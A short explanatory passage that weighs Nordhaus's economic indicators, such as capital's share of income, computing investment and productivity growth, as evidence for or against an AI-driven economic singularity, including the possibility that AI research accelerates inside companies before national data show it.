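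This implies several measurable trends. Productivity and wages should grow faster and faster, capital should grow relative to output, and the price of capital goods should fall at an increasing rate. Capital should receive a rising share of income, and computers and software should make up a rising share of capital. Consumers would also have to spend a growing share of their money on the goods whose production improves fastest. Nordhaus found that most of these trends were absent. Capital's share of income and the share of capital made up of computers and software were rising, but so slowly that he calculated the acceleration was about a century away.

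The same two indicators still give the most support to his mechanism. In late 2025, labour's share of income in the US business sector was the lowest since records began in 1947, and data-centre construction has greatly increased investment in computing. Neither trend is decisive, since labour's share has been falling for decades and an investment boom can end. Faster growth, the test that matters most to most people, has still not appeared. World output is growing by about 3% a year, and US productivity has grown faster since 2023 than in the 2010s, but not clearly faster than around 2000.

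These results count against an economy-wide singularity already well under way. They are much weaker evidence about the loop inside AI companies, where a few thousand people could double the pace of their research with almost no immediate effect on national productivity. If AI then began to replace workers on a large scale, Nordhaus's indicators should start to move, but AI research might have begun accelerating years earlier.
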